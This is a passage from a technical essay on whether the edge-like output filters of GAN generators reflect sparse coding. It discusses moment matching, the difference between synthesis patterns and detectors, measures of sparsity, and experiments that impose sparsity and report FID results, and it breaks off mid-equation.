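The baseline assumes that a generator learns correlations, and some evidence suggests that it does so early in training. A moment is an average of products of pixel values. Second-order moments give the correlations, and higher-order moments use products of three or more values. Li and Dou (2020), in *Making Method of Moments Great Again?*, consider a discriminator that can compute only polynomials of degree $q$ in the pixel values. It fails to distinguish generated from real images exactly when all their moments up to order $q$ agree. With $q = 2$, the generator has to match the variance in every direction, which is the information that PCA uses.

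Li and Dou tracked moments while training a GAN on handwritten digits. The generator's moments approached the real ones in one run but got stuck in another that differed only in its random seed. Li and Dou also tested tiny artificial generators whose correct weights they knew. The learned weights stayed away from the correct ones with discriminators of degree 2 and 3, but converged to them with a discriminator of degree 4 or a small ReLU network. Matching correlations was therefore not enough to recover the weights, even in a toy problem.

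*Forward Super-Resolution* contains a similar plot for the DCGAN trained on churches. For each 6 × 6 patch, Allen-Zhu and Li compared the moments of generated and real images and averaged the squared differences. The moments began to match after about 10 epochs, or passes through the training photographs. The plot covers patches rather than filters, so it doesn't show whether the edge-like filters appeared before, during or after the match.

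Their theory also explains how a discriminator could shape the output filters. It uses a purpose-built discriminator, which compares each patch $X$ with a pattern $w_r$ and lets the patch through only if the match exceeds a threshold $t$. The quantity that the generator then has to reproduce is a truncated moment,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(w_r \cdot X > t)\; X\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the average of the patches that pass, with all the others counted as zero. Suppose that patches really are sparse sums of atoms and that $w_r$ is a rough version of one of them. The patches that pass are then mostly those containing that atom, and their other contents tend to average out, so the average is close to the atom itself. Matching it pulls the generator's filter towards the true atom.

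What this achieves depends on the data. If the patches were Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the truncated moment would be

$$\frac{\varphi(t/\sigma)}{\sigma}\;\Sigma\, w_r, \qquad \sigma^2 = w_r^\top \Sigma\, w_r$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. The only property of the data in this expression is the covariance, so the discriminator would teach the generator correlations and nothing more. The argument for learning true atoms therefore needs the sparseness that the theory assumes. The theory also gives the output filters a head start, a rough estimate computed from a truncated covariance of real patches, whereas a DCGAN in practice starts from random weights.

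Studies of trained generators suggest that simple statistics are the easier part of an image to reproduce. *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks* (2022) finds that GANs trained on simulated medical images reproduced both the distribution of grey levels and the correlation between pixels at various distances. Natural scenes are harder to reproduce. *Statistics of deep generated images* (2017) compares them with images from a DCGAN and two other generators, using measures that include the power spectrum, contrast and the responses of random filters, and reports significant differences.

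### The controls that are missing

To claim that edge-like output filters reveal something specific about how a generator works, a researcher would need at least four comparisons:

- *Filters at initialisation*, drawn with the same scaling rule. Some random 4 × 4 filters look like edges by chance.
- *Principal components of the training patches*, at the same size as the filters. If the filters contain each component in proportion to its variance, correlations are a sufficient explanation.
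- *Generators trained on noise or phase-scrambled photographs*. Any image is a sum of waves, and phase scrambling shifts each wave by a random amount. This preserves the correlations but destroys the edges, which exist only where many waves line up. If the filters still look like edges, real edges did not cause them.
- *A blind or numerical edge score*. A program can measure how well a Gabor pattern fits each filter, or how much more strongly the filter matches stripes at its best angle than at others. Alternatively, people can judge trained and control filters without knowing which are which.

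No published study appears to have run any of these tests on a generator's output filters, but two experiments on generators are similar. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) replaces the random filters of an untrained StyleGAN2, a later and larger GAN design, with randomly chosen 3 × 3 wavelets, which are small oriented patterns. In one variant, the images have visible oriented structure. This shows that edge-like filters can make edge-like images, but not why training would produce such filters. In *Forward Super-Resolution*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained only a generator's last hidden layer and output layer, leaving the earlier layers random, and the images were very bad. This is evidence that the earlier layers matter. A more relevant experiment would freeze random output filters and train everything else.

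Researchers have run both kinds of control on classifiers. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) measures the filters instead of relying on how a grid of them looks. For each principal component of the training patches, it averages the squared dot product of that component with the filters. The square roots of these averages form the "energy profile". Training VGG11 on CIFAR-10 changed the first layer and produced similar profiles from different random starts. The trained profiles had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, but −0.13 with the profiles of the initial filters.

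The change has little to do with recognising objects. When Chowers and Weiss retrained the network on random labels, so that it could not learn to recognise objects, the profile still had a correlation of 0.90 with the profile from training on the true labels. In deep versions of the network, freezing the first layer at its random initial weights made almost no difference to performance, because later layers compensated. A formula derived for a simple linear network uses only the second-order statistics of the images, yet it fitted the profiles of real classifiers very well.

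Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) reached a compatible result in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* They pooled the 5 × 5 first-layer filters of 70 classifiers trained on random labels and found that the main directions of variation among the filters matched those of the image patches. They note that this match is not obvious from individual filters, so someone looking at a grid of filters can miss a dependence on correlations as well as see structure that isn't there.

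The specific profiles don't carry over to generators. Chowers and Weiss found that first layers partly whiten their input, which weakens its strongest components, whereas an output layer has to produce those components at full strength. The general finding may still carry over, namely that correlations in the training images can make filters far from random and consistent from one run to the next.

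Numerical scores can also distinguish networks whose filters look alike. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* compares three networks trained on a million patches of natural images: a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder and a sparse coding network. All three learned oriented, Gabor-like filters, so someone who saw only the filters could easily have concluded that all three used sparse coding. But the units of the sparse coding network were more selective for orientation.

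### How much oriented filters help

Even if a generator learned properly oriented filters, they might matter less than their prominence in the literature suggests. Eichhorn and colleagues measured how much better ICA's oriented patterns describe natural images than patterns that only remove correlations. Their main measure was redundancy, the statistical dependence that remains between the coefficients of a patch. On 7 × 7 colour patches, a random decorrelating transform removed about 4.07 bits of redundancy per component, and ICA removed another 0.13 bits, a gain of 3.2%. For grey patches, the gain was 2.4%. They also report that Bethge's earlier work on grey images had consistently found a gain of less than 5%.

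In a test closer to image compression, PCA needed up to one bit less per component than ICA for the same reconstruction error. Eichhorn and colleagues also fitted a two-parameter model that does not depend on the shape of the filters and describes only the overall contrast of a whitened patch. It predicted the patches better than the ICA model did, although ICA had more than 10,000 parameters on colour patches.

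Eichhorn and colleagues used the colour images on which earlier authors had reported gains of over 100% for ICA, and published their code and data, so an unfavourable choice of images is unlikely to explain their small figure. But that figure applies to linear descriptions of small patches. Photographs also have plenty of higher-order structure, such as contours that continue from one patch to the next, and a generator's earlier layers can build this structure by arranging where the stamps fall. Those layers might produce similar contours even with less edge-like output filters, just as the later layers of Chowers and Weiss's classifiers compensated for a random first layer.

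## Painted patterns and detectors

A generator's output layer paints an output filter into the image, at a strength given by the activation. A detector works in the opposite direction, starting from an existing image. It multiplies its weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, and a high total is supposed to indicate that its pattern is present. People confuse these two operations when they call a filter an "edge detector" because its picture looks like an edge.

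Signal processing has separate names for the two, synthesis and analysis. Leaving out the bias and the tanh, they are

$$x = W s \quad\text{(synthesis)} \qquad\qquad s = V x \quad\text{(analysis)}$$

Here $x$ is the image as a single list of pixel values and $s$ is the list of activations. Each column of $W$ is an output filter at one position, and each row of $V$ is a detector. "Sparse" also has two meanings, according to *Frame-based Sparse Analysis and Synthesis Signal Representations and Parseval K-SVD* (2018). In the synthesis model, a few atoms add up to the image, while in the analysis model, most detectors give zero.

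Some methods learn both matrices. *Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network* (2010) describes a form of sparse coding that trains an encoder alongside the dictionary, to predict the coefficients quickly. It interprets the dictionary's columns as basis vectors and the encoder's rows as filters, or receptive fields. A generator has only $W$, so its output filters are synthesis patterns. Treating them as detectors as well means assuming that $V = W^\top$, which gives

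$$W^\top x = W^\top W s$$

This equals $s$ for every $s$ only if $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix. The entries of $W^\top W$ are the inner products of the filters with themselves and each other, so every filter must have length 1 and be orthogonal to the others, which makes the columns of $W$ orthonormal.

### Two atoms that overlap

Suppose two atoms of length 1, $a_1$ and $a_2$, have an inner product of 0.8. An image made of $a_1$ alone gives responses of 1 and 0.8, so the second "detector" fires although its atom is not in the image. A threshold of 0.9 would suppress this false response, but if the image contained $a_1$ at strength 2, the false response would rise to 1.6 and exceed the threshold.

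The correct detectors come from inverting the matrix of inner products:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 \\ -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first detector is therefore $v_1 = 2.78\,a_1 - 2.22\,a_2$, and the second is the same with the atoms swapped. A row of four grey pixels is enough to show how this affects the pictures.

| | Weights | Response to $a_1$ | Response to $a_2$ |
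|---|---|---|---|
| Atom $a_1$ | 0.63, 0.63, 0.32, 0.32 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Atom $a_2$ | 0.32, 0.32, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Detector $v_1$ | 1.05, 1.05, −0.53, −0.53 | 1 | 0 |
| Detector $v_2$ | −0.53, −0.53, 1.05, 1.05 | 0 | 1 |

Both atoms are light patches with a step in the middle, whereas the detectors have negative weights on one side and are proper edges. A generator with these two filters would paint with patches, but a network would need edge detectors to recover the generator's activations.

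The detector $v_1$ for $a_1$ also depends on $a_2$. If a third atom joined the dictionary, $v_1$ would generally have to change even though $a_1$ stayed the same, so a detector can't be computed from its own atom alone. Separating similar atoms also amplifies noise. The detectors have length 1.67, which makes random pixel noise 1.67 times as large in their responses as in those of the atoms. If the atoms had an inner product of 0.95, the factor would be 3.2.

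### The same mistake in neuroimaging

This problem has had real consequences in brain research. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes forward models, which express the measurements as sums of patterns, from backward models, which extract a signal from the measurements. Forward models correspond to synthesis and backward models to analysis.

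In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, one sensor records a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Someone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that both sensors pick up the brain signal. In another example, two experimental conditions differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

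They also derive a conversion between the two. With the letters used above,

$$W = \Sigma_x\, V^\top\, \Sigma_s^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the measurements and $\Sigma_s$ that of the extracted signals. The detectors are proportional to the patterns if the signals are uncorrelated and the measurements are too. Haufe and colleagues say that neuroimaging data hardly ever meet the second condition. Photographs don't meet it either, since neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

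A generator's output filters belong to a forward model, the kind whose weights Haufe and colleagues consider interpretable. A picture of an output filter shows which pixels its channel affects, in which direction and by how much. The first layer of a discriminator or classifier is a backward model, and its weights can be large at pixels that matter only for cancelling something else. Discriminator filters therefore need more cautious interpretation than output filters, even if the two look alike.

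### Detectors and patterns from photographs

Bell and Sejnowski, in *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, computed both detectors and patterns for real images. They trained ICA on 17,595 grey patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of trees and leaves, which gave 144 detectors, and inverted the detector matrix to get the 144 matching patterns. The detectors were generally localised, and by their rough count 106 were oriented. The patterns were also oriented, but not localised. For PCA, the detectors and patterns were the same because principal components are orthogonal.

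The difference depended on preprocessing. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on Olshausen's photographs, which had already been whitened and low-pass filtered, the patterns were localised Gabor patches. This fits the conversion formula, because whitening removes the correlations between pixels that make detectors and patterns differ. Radford and colleagues didn't whiten the photographs for their DCGANs, so the localised strokes of classical sparse coding are a doubtful guide to how a DCGAN's output filters should look.

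In deep classifiers, weights and patterns seem to differ as well. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) starts from a two-pixel version of the heartbeat example. If the distracting pattern changes direction, the weights have to turn with it, even though the signal's direction stays the same. If unstructured noise replaces the distracting pattern, the best weights point along the signal.

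To find out which situation is typical, Kindermans and colleagues tested the neurons of VGG16, a large image classifier. For each neuron, they compared the direction of its weights with a direction learned from the data, and the learned direction captured more of the information in the neuron's input. They also showed that guided backpropagation, applied to a linear model, just returns the weights. Radford and colleagues used guided backpropagation for their pictures of the DCGAN discriminator, so those pictures don't necessarily show the patterns the features detect.

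### The discriminator's first layer

*Forward Super-Resolution* shows the generator's output filters beside those of the discriminator's first hidden layer, which also has 64 colour filters of 6 × 6 pixels. Allen-Zhu and Li call the discriminator's filters "edge-color detectors". They cite the similarity between the two sets to justify treating the two layers as equal in their analysis, which they consider "a reasonable approximation".

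A lot depends on this step. In their algorithm, the discriminator's first layer doesn't learn anything by itself. The algorithm periodically copies the filters from an earlier state of the generator and trains only the parameters that come after them. The discriminator compares each patch $X$ with the copied filters $W^D$, and the responses serve as estimates of the activations:

$$(W^D)^\top X \approx S$$

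Later steps use these estimates to compare real with generated images. One part of the discriminator measures how often and how strongly each channel is active, and another measures which pairs of channels are active together. The generator learns its first hidden layer by matching both. If the responses mixed up the atoms, as in the example with 0.8, the generator would be matching the wrong quantities.

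In the theory they don't get mixed up, because the theorem assumes orthonormal filters and cuts the image into patches that do not overlap. The stamps of an ordinary DCGAN do overlap, so each filter must also be orthogonal to shifted copies of itself and of every other filter. Filters of even colour don't meet this condition. In Inkawhich's generator, a flat 4 × 4 filter of length 1 has an inner product of 0.5 with a copy of itself shifted two pixels to the side, and 0.25 with a copy shifted two pixels along both axes. Used as a detector, it would respond to a single stamp at all eight neighbouring positions. Exact orthonormality is impossible in that network anyway, because its dictionary is overcomplete.

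Another reason for doubt is that, according to *Feature Purification*, ordinary training adds a small mixture of other atoms to a classifier's filters, even when training starts from the exact atoms. Because the mixture is small and a GAN's discriminator has a different task from a classifier, this is an argument against exact equality more than against resemblance. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the analysis of a discriminator that exactly matches practice as an open problem.

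### From resemblance to measurement

The two grids are reasonable evidence that both layers learned oriented and coloured patterns. However, correlations between pixels in the shared training photographs could produce such patterns in both layers without any closer match between individual filters.

An atom and its detector can also be impossible to tell apart by eye. Atom $a_1$ and detector $v_1$ from the table look identical when each is displayed on its own scale, although their normalised inner product is only 0.6. Visual comparison therefore wouldn't show whether the discriminator had copied the atom, which gives false responses, or learned the correct detector.

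Two matrices of inner products would separate these cases, and both require only the weights.

The matrix $W^\top W$ compares the generator's filters with each other, and its off-diagonal entries give the size of the false responses. For filters of length 1, the response of filter $r$ is

$$s_r + \sum_{q \neq r} (w_r \cdot w_q)\, s_q$$

where $w_r$ and $w_q$ are columns of $W$. In a convolutional generator, the comparison has to include the shifted copies.

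The matrix $(W^D)^\top W$ compares the two networks. Each entry is the response of one discriminator filter to a single stamp of one output filter. In the two-atom example, a discriminator that had copied the atoms would give 1 and 0.8 in each row, and one with the correct detectors would give 1 and 0. In real networks, the order and scale of the filters are arbitrary, so the test is whether each row has one large entry, in a different column for each row, and small entries elsewhere. The size of the best match should also be compared with chance. Among 64 filters of pure noise with 108 numbers each, the best match for a given filter would typically have a normalised inner product of about 0.25 in absolute value. Smooth filters would match better by chance, so a fairer baseline would use random filters with the same correlations as photographs.

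No published study appears to report either matrix for a GAN. The closest recent measurements come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's internal activations as sparse sums of learned directions. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) tested whether each vector corresponds to a coherent group of words or word fragments. In Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder vectors often did in early layers but hardly ever in later ones, while the share of decoder vectors that did rose from almost none to more than half. In the Gemma 2 models, the two vectors of a feature were closely aligned and gave similar results. Detectors can therefore resemble their corresponding patterns in one network but not in another.

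Even if the generator's patterns matched the discriminator's well, $(W^D)^\top W$ would show only how the discriminator's first layer responds to a stamp, not whether its later layers use that response. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out a similar gap in sparse autoencoders, where a decoder atom can be in the right place while the encoder almost never activates it, and only an intervention can reveal this.

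The more filters are active at once, the closer to orthogonal they need to be. Pure-noise filters with 108 numbers each have inner products of about 0.1 in size. If all 64 filters are active at strength 1, the false responses add up to a typical error of 0.76 in each estimated activation. With only four active, the error falls to about 0.17.

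## Whether each patch uses only a few filters

Patches also become harder to explain when many filters are active at once. The dictionary reading explains a patch by naming the atoms in it, such as an edge on top of an even orange, and this works only if a few atoms account for most of the patch. In Inkawhich's generator, each colour value away from the border is a sum of 256 products. If half of the activations are zero, 128 products remain. If these all have the same size and random signs, most of them cancel, and their sum is typically about √128, or 11, times the size of one product. Removing one product then changes the value by about 9%. With only eight non-zero products, removing one changes it by about 35%.

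When 128 small contributions overlap, an edge in the image can be what remains after dozens of filters of various shapes partly cancel each other, even if none of those filters looks like an edge. A grid of the filters would still show the weights accurately, but it wouldn't explain how the generator made any particular patch.

### Ways of counting

Sparse coding has several measures of sparsity, which can lead to different conclusions about whether the same activations are sparse. Here are invented activations for four channels at three neighbouring positions in a row.

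| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

- The *share of non-zeros* is 6 out of 12, or 50%.
- $L_0$ is the number of non-zeros, here 6.
- $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute values, here 9.1.
- $L_{0,\infty}$ is the largest number of non-zero activations that affect any one pixel. If the filters are twice as wide as the stride, two neighbouring positions reach each pixel in this row, so the count is 5.

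The dictionary reading is about individual patches, so the local count $L_{0,\infty}$ fits it best. The share for the whole image could be low even if patches on the face used many filters, because patches in the background might use almost none.

$L_1$ has a different weakness, which is that it depends on scale. Halving every activation and doubling every filter weight leaves the image unchanged and lowers $L_1$ from 9.1 to 4.55, although nothing has become sparser. Counting non-zero activations avoids this problem, but then the 0.1 in the table counts as much as the 3. In generators with leaky ReLUs, almost no activation is exactly zero, so a count needs a threshold. The threshold should apply to the activation multiplied by the length of its filter, because the size of the activation alone is arbitrary.

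### How batch normalisation and ReLU set the active share

In a DCGAN, the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of batch normalisation largely determine how often a channel is active. They turn its values into $\gamma \hat{u} + \beta$, where $\hat{u}$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the ReLU keeps only the positive ones. If $\gamma$ is positive and $\hat{u}$ is roughly Gaussian,

$$P(\text{active}) = P(\gamma\hat{u} + \beta > 0) = \Phi(\beta/\gamma)$$

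where $\Phi(t)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $t$. The last two columns below apply this to Inkawhich's generator, on the assumption that all 64 channels have the same ratio.

| $\beta/\gamma$ | Share active | Active channels per position | Stamps per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 54 | 215 |
| 0 | 50% | 32 | 128 |
| −1 | 16% | 10 | 41 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 1.5 | 6 |

Training starts in the row for 0. For each pixel to get only a few stamps, training would have to lower the shifts of most channels to about −2 times the scale.

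The Gaussian assumption is plausible because each value is a sum of hundreds of products, but a channel that responds strongly to something rare would have a long tail. For any distribution shape, Cantelli's inequality limits the share to $1/(1+t^2)$ at a ratio of $-t$, which is 50% at −1 and 20% at −2.

The size of the image suggests that a sparse code should use at most 12 activations per grid position. Each position accounts for 12 colour values, so a generator that uses more activations than that describes the patch with more numbers than the patch contains. With 64 channels, 12 active ones are 19%, which corresponds to a ratio of about −0.9. Sparse codes can have a much lower share. The 4.05% that *Feature Purification* reports for a classifier's filters would mean two or three of 64 channels per position, at a ratio of about −1.7.

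Since $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are stored with the weights, anyone with a trained DCGAN can estimate every channel's active share without generating an image. But the estimate is an average over images and positions, so it can't show whether the channels are active in the same places.

### Two verdicts on trained generators

In *Forward Super-Resolution*, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how likely each channel of the DCGAN trained on churches is to have an activation above zero, over random vectors. They did the same for pairs and triples of channels in the same patch, and drew histograms of all three before and after training. They conclude that the trained network's activations are sparse and "not-too-positively correlated", although they did not use a penalty to encourage either property.

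Correlations between channels affect how many are active at each position, even when the average stays the same. For example, if each of 64 channels is active 10% of the time, the average is 6.4 active channels per position. If the channels are independent, most positions have between 4 and 9 active. If they all switch on together, a tenth of the positions have all 64 active and the rest have none, so no patch is a combination of a few atoms. Allen-Zhu and Li expect the opposite tendency in images, since a patch that uses a horizontal edge is less likely to also use a vertical one.

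The histograms for pairs and triples are weaker evidence than they may seem, because joint activations can become rarer simply because each channel is active less often. Suppose training lowered every channel's share from 50% to 25%. Even if the channels were independent throughout, the share for pairs would fall from 25% to 6.25%, and the share for triples from 12.5% to 1.6%. To detect a change in correlation, one would have to divide the probability that two channels are active together by the product of their separate probabilities, a ratio that equals 1 for independent channels.

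All the channels in the trained network are still active some of the time, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute mainly to batch normalisation. The calculation above supports this explanation. On a 32 × 32 grid, a batch of 128 images contains 131,072 values for each channel. If they are Gaussian, the largest is usually more than four standard deviations above the mean, so a channel would be inactive throughout the batch only if its ratio were below about −4.

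Ganz and Elad, however, examined the feature maps that enter the output layer of an ordinary DCGAN trained on CIFAR-10 and found the sparsity "not sufficient" for their interpretation of generators as sparse coding. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | *Forward Super-Resolution* | Ganz and Elad |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | churches | CIFAR-10 |
| Training | multi-scale gradients | ordinary adversarial training |
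| Layers | every hidden layer | the layer before the output layer |
| Measure | probability that a channel, pair or triple is active | share of non-zeros |
| Comparison | the same network before training | generators with imposed sparsity |
| Verdict | sparse | not sparse enough |

Both papers graph the share of active channels, but neither gives a number in its text to support its conclusion. The theorem in *Forward Super-Resolution* doesn't set a threshold either. Its sparsity assumption describes how the share shrinks as the number of channels grows, so it allows almost any share for a layer with 64 channels.

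The comparison in the table explains much of the disagreement, since both verdicts could be correct for the same network. If the churches network started with its shifts at zero, about half of its activations were positive before training, so a fall to 25% would look like a clear move towards sparsity. But 25% of the 128 channels in Ganz and Elad's generator would be 32 active atoms at each position, for only 12 colour values.

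They could also reflect real differences between the networks. Multi-scale training, for example, may change how many channels a hidden layer uses. The CIFAR-10 result bears most directly on ordinary DCGANs, and it is unfavourable to the dictionary reading, although it comes from researchers who were hoping to find sparsity. Allen-Zhu and Li argue from their histograms that the unknown network behind real photographs could reasonably be even sparser than the trained one. That is a modelling assumption, which we can't test with the histograms.

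### Imposing sparsity during training

After finding too little sparsity, Ganz and Elad changed the training to get more. They tried three methods on the activations that enter the output layer:

- An $L_1$ penalty adds the sum of the absolute values to the generator's loss.
- An $L_0$ constraint allows a fixed number of non-zeros in the whole stack of feature maps. An extra step in the network keeps the largest activations and sets the others to zero.
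- A local constraint applies the same step separately at each grid position, so that every position keeps only its largest few activations. Ganz and Elad call the column of activations at one position a "needle".

The local constraint approximates $L_{0,\infty}$, which is hard to enforce exactly because stamps from neighbouring positions overlap in the image. Away from the border, four positions reach each pixel, so limiting each position to $k$ activations guarantees at most $4k$ stamps per pixel.

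The methods distribute the activations differently. With the $L_1$ penalty or the $L_0$ constraint, the central positions, where most CIFAR-10 photographs have their object, had more non-zeros than the others. An overall share of non-zeros is misleading here, because the object is presumably the part that a reader of the dictionary would most like to explain. Only the local constraint limits the number of atoms used there.

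Ganz and Elad also tested a multi-layer version. Here the coefficients of the image are themselves sums of patterns from another dictionary:

$$x = D_1 \Gamma_1, \qquad \Gamma_1 = D_2 \Gamma_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = D_1 D_2\, \Gamma_2$$

$D_1$ contains the output filters, $\Gamma_1$ their activations, and $\Gamma_2$ the activations one layer earlier. Each column of $D_2$ gives the weights for combining output filters into a larger atom. Both $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ have to be sparse. The same scheme can continue through more layers.

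Sparsity in $\Gamma_2$ alone would not make $\Gamma_1$ sparse. In the paper's DCGAN, each recipe covers 3 × 3 positions and 128 channels, so it has 1,152 entries. If all of them were nonzero, a single nonzero entry in $\Gamma_2$ could produce 1,152 nonzero entries in $\Gamma_1$. The recipes must therefore be sparse too, or their contributions must largely cancel. The multi-layer version in the experiments applies the local constraint at more than one layer.

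### What happened to the images

Ganz and Elad trained nine GAN designs on CIFAR-10, with and without these methods, and compared their FID. This score measures how closely the distribution of generated images matches that of real ones, and lower is better. The table shows the results for DCGAN, for the much larger BigGAN, and for the three designs whose score got worse with one of the methods. Of these three, WGAN-GP uses a different training objective, SAGAN adds a mechanism that connects distant parts of the image, and SSGAN gives the discriminator an extra task. The last two rows are for BigGANs trained on only part of the data.

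| Generator | Ordinary | Local | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | Multi-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 37.75 | 34.45 | 35.53 | 35.52 | 32.30 |
| WGAN-GP | 30.06 | 28.97 | 28.51 | 30.59 | 28.04 |
| SAGAN | 18.39 | 18.23 | 18.37 | 18.48 | 18.09 |
| SSGAN | 11.40 | 11.19 | 11.57 | 11.11 | 10.92 |
| BigGAN | 8.23 | 7.58 | 7.50 | 7.68 | 7.66 |
| BigGAN, 20% of the data | 20.25 | 19.78 | 19.96 | – | 17.72 |
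| BigGAN, 10% of the data | 38.33 | 42.52 | 35.72 | – | 37.77 |

Including the designs left out here, FID fell in 44 of 48 comparisons with an ordinary generator and rose in four. The largest rise by far, from 38.33 to 42.52, came from the local constraint with 10% of the data. When Ganz and Elad repeated that experiment with a BigGAN that also used data augmentation (small random changes to the images the discriminator receives), the local constraint gave the best result, 15.30 compared with 16.80. So the local constraint does not always raise FID when the dataset is small.

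Many of the differences are too small to interpret individually. The table gives one score per cell and no spread over repeated runs, so it is unclear whether SAGAN's change from 18.39 to 18.37 is more than random variation. Picking the best of four methods for each design also makes the gains look larger than they are. If the methods had no effect and the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of four would still be about 0.3 below average.

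The multi-layer version avoids this problem because it can be judged without picking. It lowered FID for all nine designs and in all four experiments with less data. Thirteen fair coin tosses all come up heads only once in 8,192 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. The size of the gain varies, though, from 14% for DCGAN to 2% for SAGAN.

A denoising experiment gives some support from outside GANs. Deep Image Prior is a method that trains a generator from scratch to reproduce a single noisy picture and stops before it reproduces the noise. It uses no discriminator and no collection of photographs, so the result depends heavily on which images the network's design makes easy to produce. When Ganz and Elad added their constraints, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) rose from 28.74 to 29.03 decibels with the local constraint and to 29.22 with $L_0$. This time they repeated the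 runs, and they reported uncertainties between 0.03 and 0.06. The 0.48 decibel gain with $L_0$ means about 10% less squared error. However, the network was an encoder–decoder, and the constraints applied to the encoder's representations at several scales, so the experiment provides little evidence about output filters in particular.

Sparse coding may explain these gains, but setting small activations to zero also limits what a generator can do, and many kinds of limit help an oversized network to train. One control would set the same number of activations to zero at random. Another would reduce the number of channels until the layer had as many activations as the sparse layer has non-zero ones. If either control lowered FID by as much, the gains would not be evidence that images suit a sparse dictionary.

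Even if sparse coding is the right explanation, the benefit from added sparsity suggests that ordinary generators are not sparse, at least for these networks. If an ordinary DCGAN already used only a few atoms per position, keeping only the largest few would remove almost nothing and hardly change FID. Ganz and Elad present their view as an interpretation of existing generators, but their experiments support it better as advice on how to build new ones.

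A trainable module after each transposed convolution can learn to make the feature maps sparse, so the sparsity doesn't have to be set by hand. This approach has also lowered FID compared with an ordinary WGAN-GP.

### What sparse generators learn to paint

FID measures only the finished images, but for the dictionary reading it matters more whether sparsity changes the patterns attached to individual activations. *Inducing Hierarchical Compositional Model by Sparsifying Generator Network* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 64 × 64 pixel images of faces, clothed people, cars and bedrooms.

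For each training image, they ran a noisy search for random vectors that reproduce it and adjusted the generator to reduce the remaining error, so their generator is not a standard GAN. An additional network, trained to assign low "energy" to real images and higher energy to generated ones, had a role similar to a discriminator's. They enforced sparsity by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero (a top-$k$ rule).

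The rule differs between layers. The layer nearest the random vector has 3,200 channels on a 4 × 4 grid and keeps 8 channels at each position, or 0.25%. The next three stages keep the strongest quarter of the positions in each feature map. With 512, 256 and 128 channels, that leaves on average at most 128, 64 and 32 active channels per position. This is not very sparse, and a $\beta/\gamma$ ratio of about −0.7 would have a similar effect in a DCGAN. These stages don't limit the number of active channels at any one position, so many feature maps could keep their activations around the eyes of a face and leave the cheeks almost empty.

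Xing and colleagues found Gabor-like and blob-like patterns at the most basic level of the hierarchy, and recognisable eyes, noses and mouths at the level of parts. They measured how closely the part-level patterns matched the training images using normalised cross-correlation, which is unaffected by overall brightness and contrast and gives 1 for a perfect match.

| Images | Without sparsity | With sparsity |
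|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Clothed people | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Cars | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Bedrooms | 0.23 | 0.72 |

This is the clearest evidence that sparsity makes single activations easier to interpret. It also fits the blurry clouds that Dosovitskiy and colleagues obtained from single units in the earlier layers of their chair generator. When many activations combine to form an eye or nose, each can contribute something shapeless, but when only a few are available, each must produce a larger share of it. A generator trained with the energy network but without the top-$k$ rule did not produce meaningful parts, so the energy network was not responsible.

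The scores don't measure output filters, though. The part-level patterns belong to activations on an 8 × 8 grid, seven convolutions before the picture, where one activation can affect up to 38 × 38 pixels. The output filters are only 3 × 3 pixels, which is too small for a Gabor-like stroke. The top-$k$ rule also doesn't apply to the 64 feature maps that enter the output layer. A generator can therefore have sparse and meaningful parts without using its output filters sparsely.

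The FID results don't show whether sparsity improved the images. On CelebA, the sparse generator scored 16.62, compared with 18.85 for the best of seven other methods, but those methods also used different networks and training.

A smaller experiment did apply sparsity directly to the output filters. In *Inducing Sparse Coding and And-Or Grammar from Generator Network*, Xing, Zhu and Wu (2019) trained a generator with one fully connected layer and two transposed convolution layers on 5,000 CelebA faces. Their top-$k$ rule ranks all activations in a layer together, across channels and positions, as the $L_0$ constraint does. They assume, without measuring it, that an ordinary generator is "a dense model without sparsity".

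They also show how to split an image into contributions from an earlier layer. For one generated image, they record which activations survive the ReLU and the top-$k$ rule at every layer. With this record fixed, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so the image is

$$Y = \tanh\Big(\sum_j s_j B_j\Big)$$

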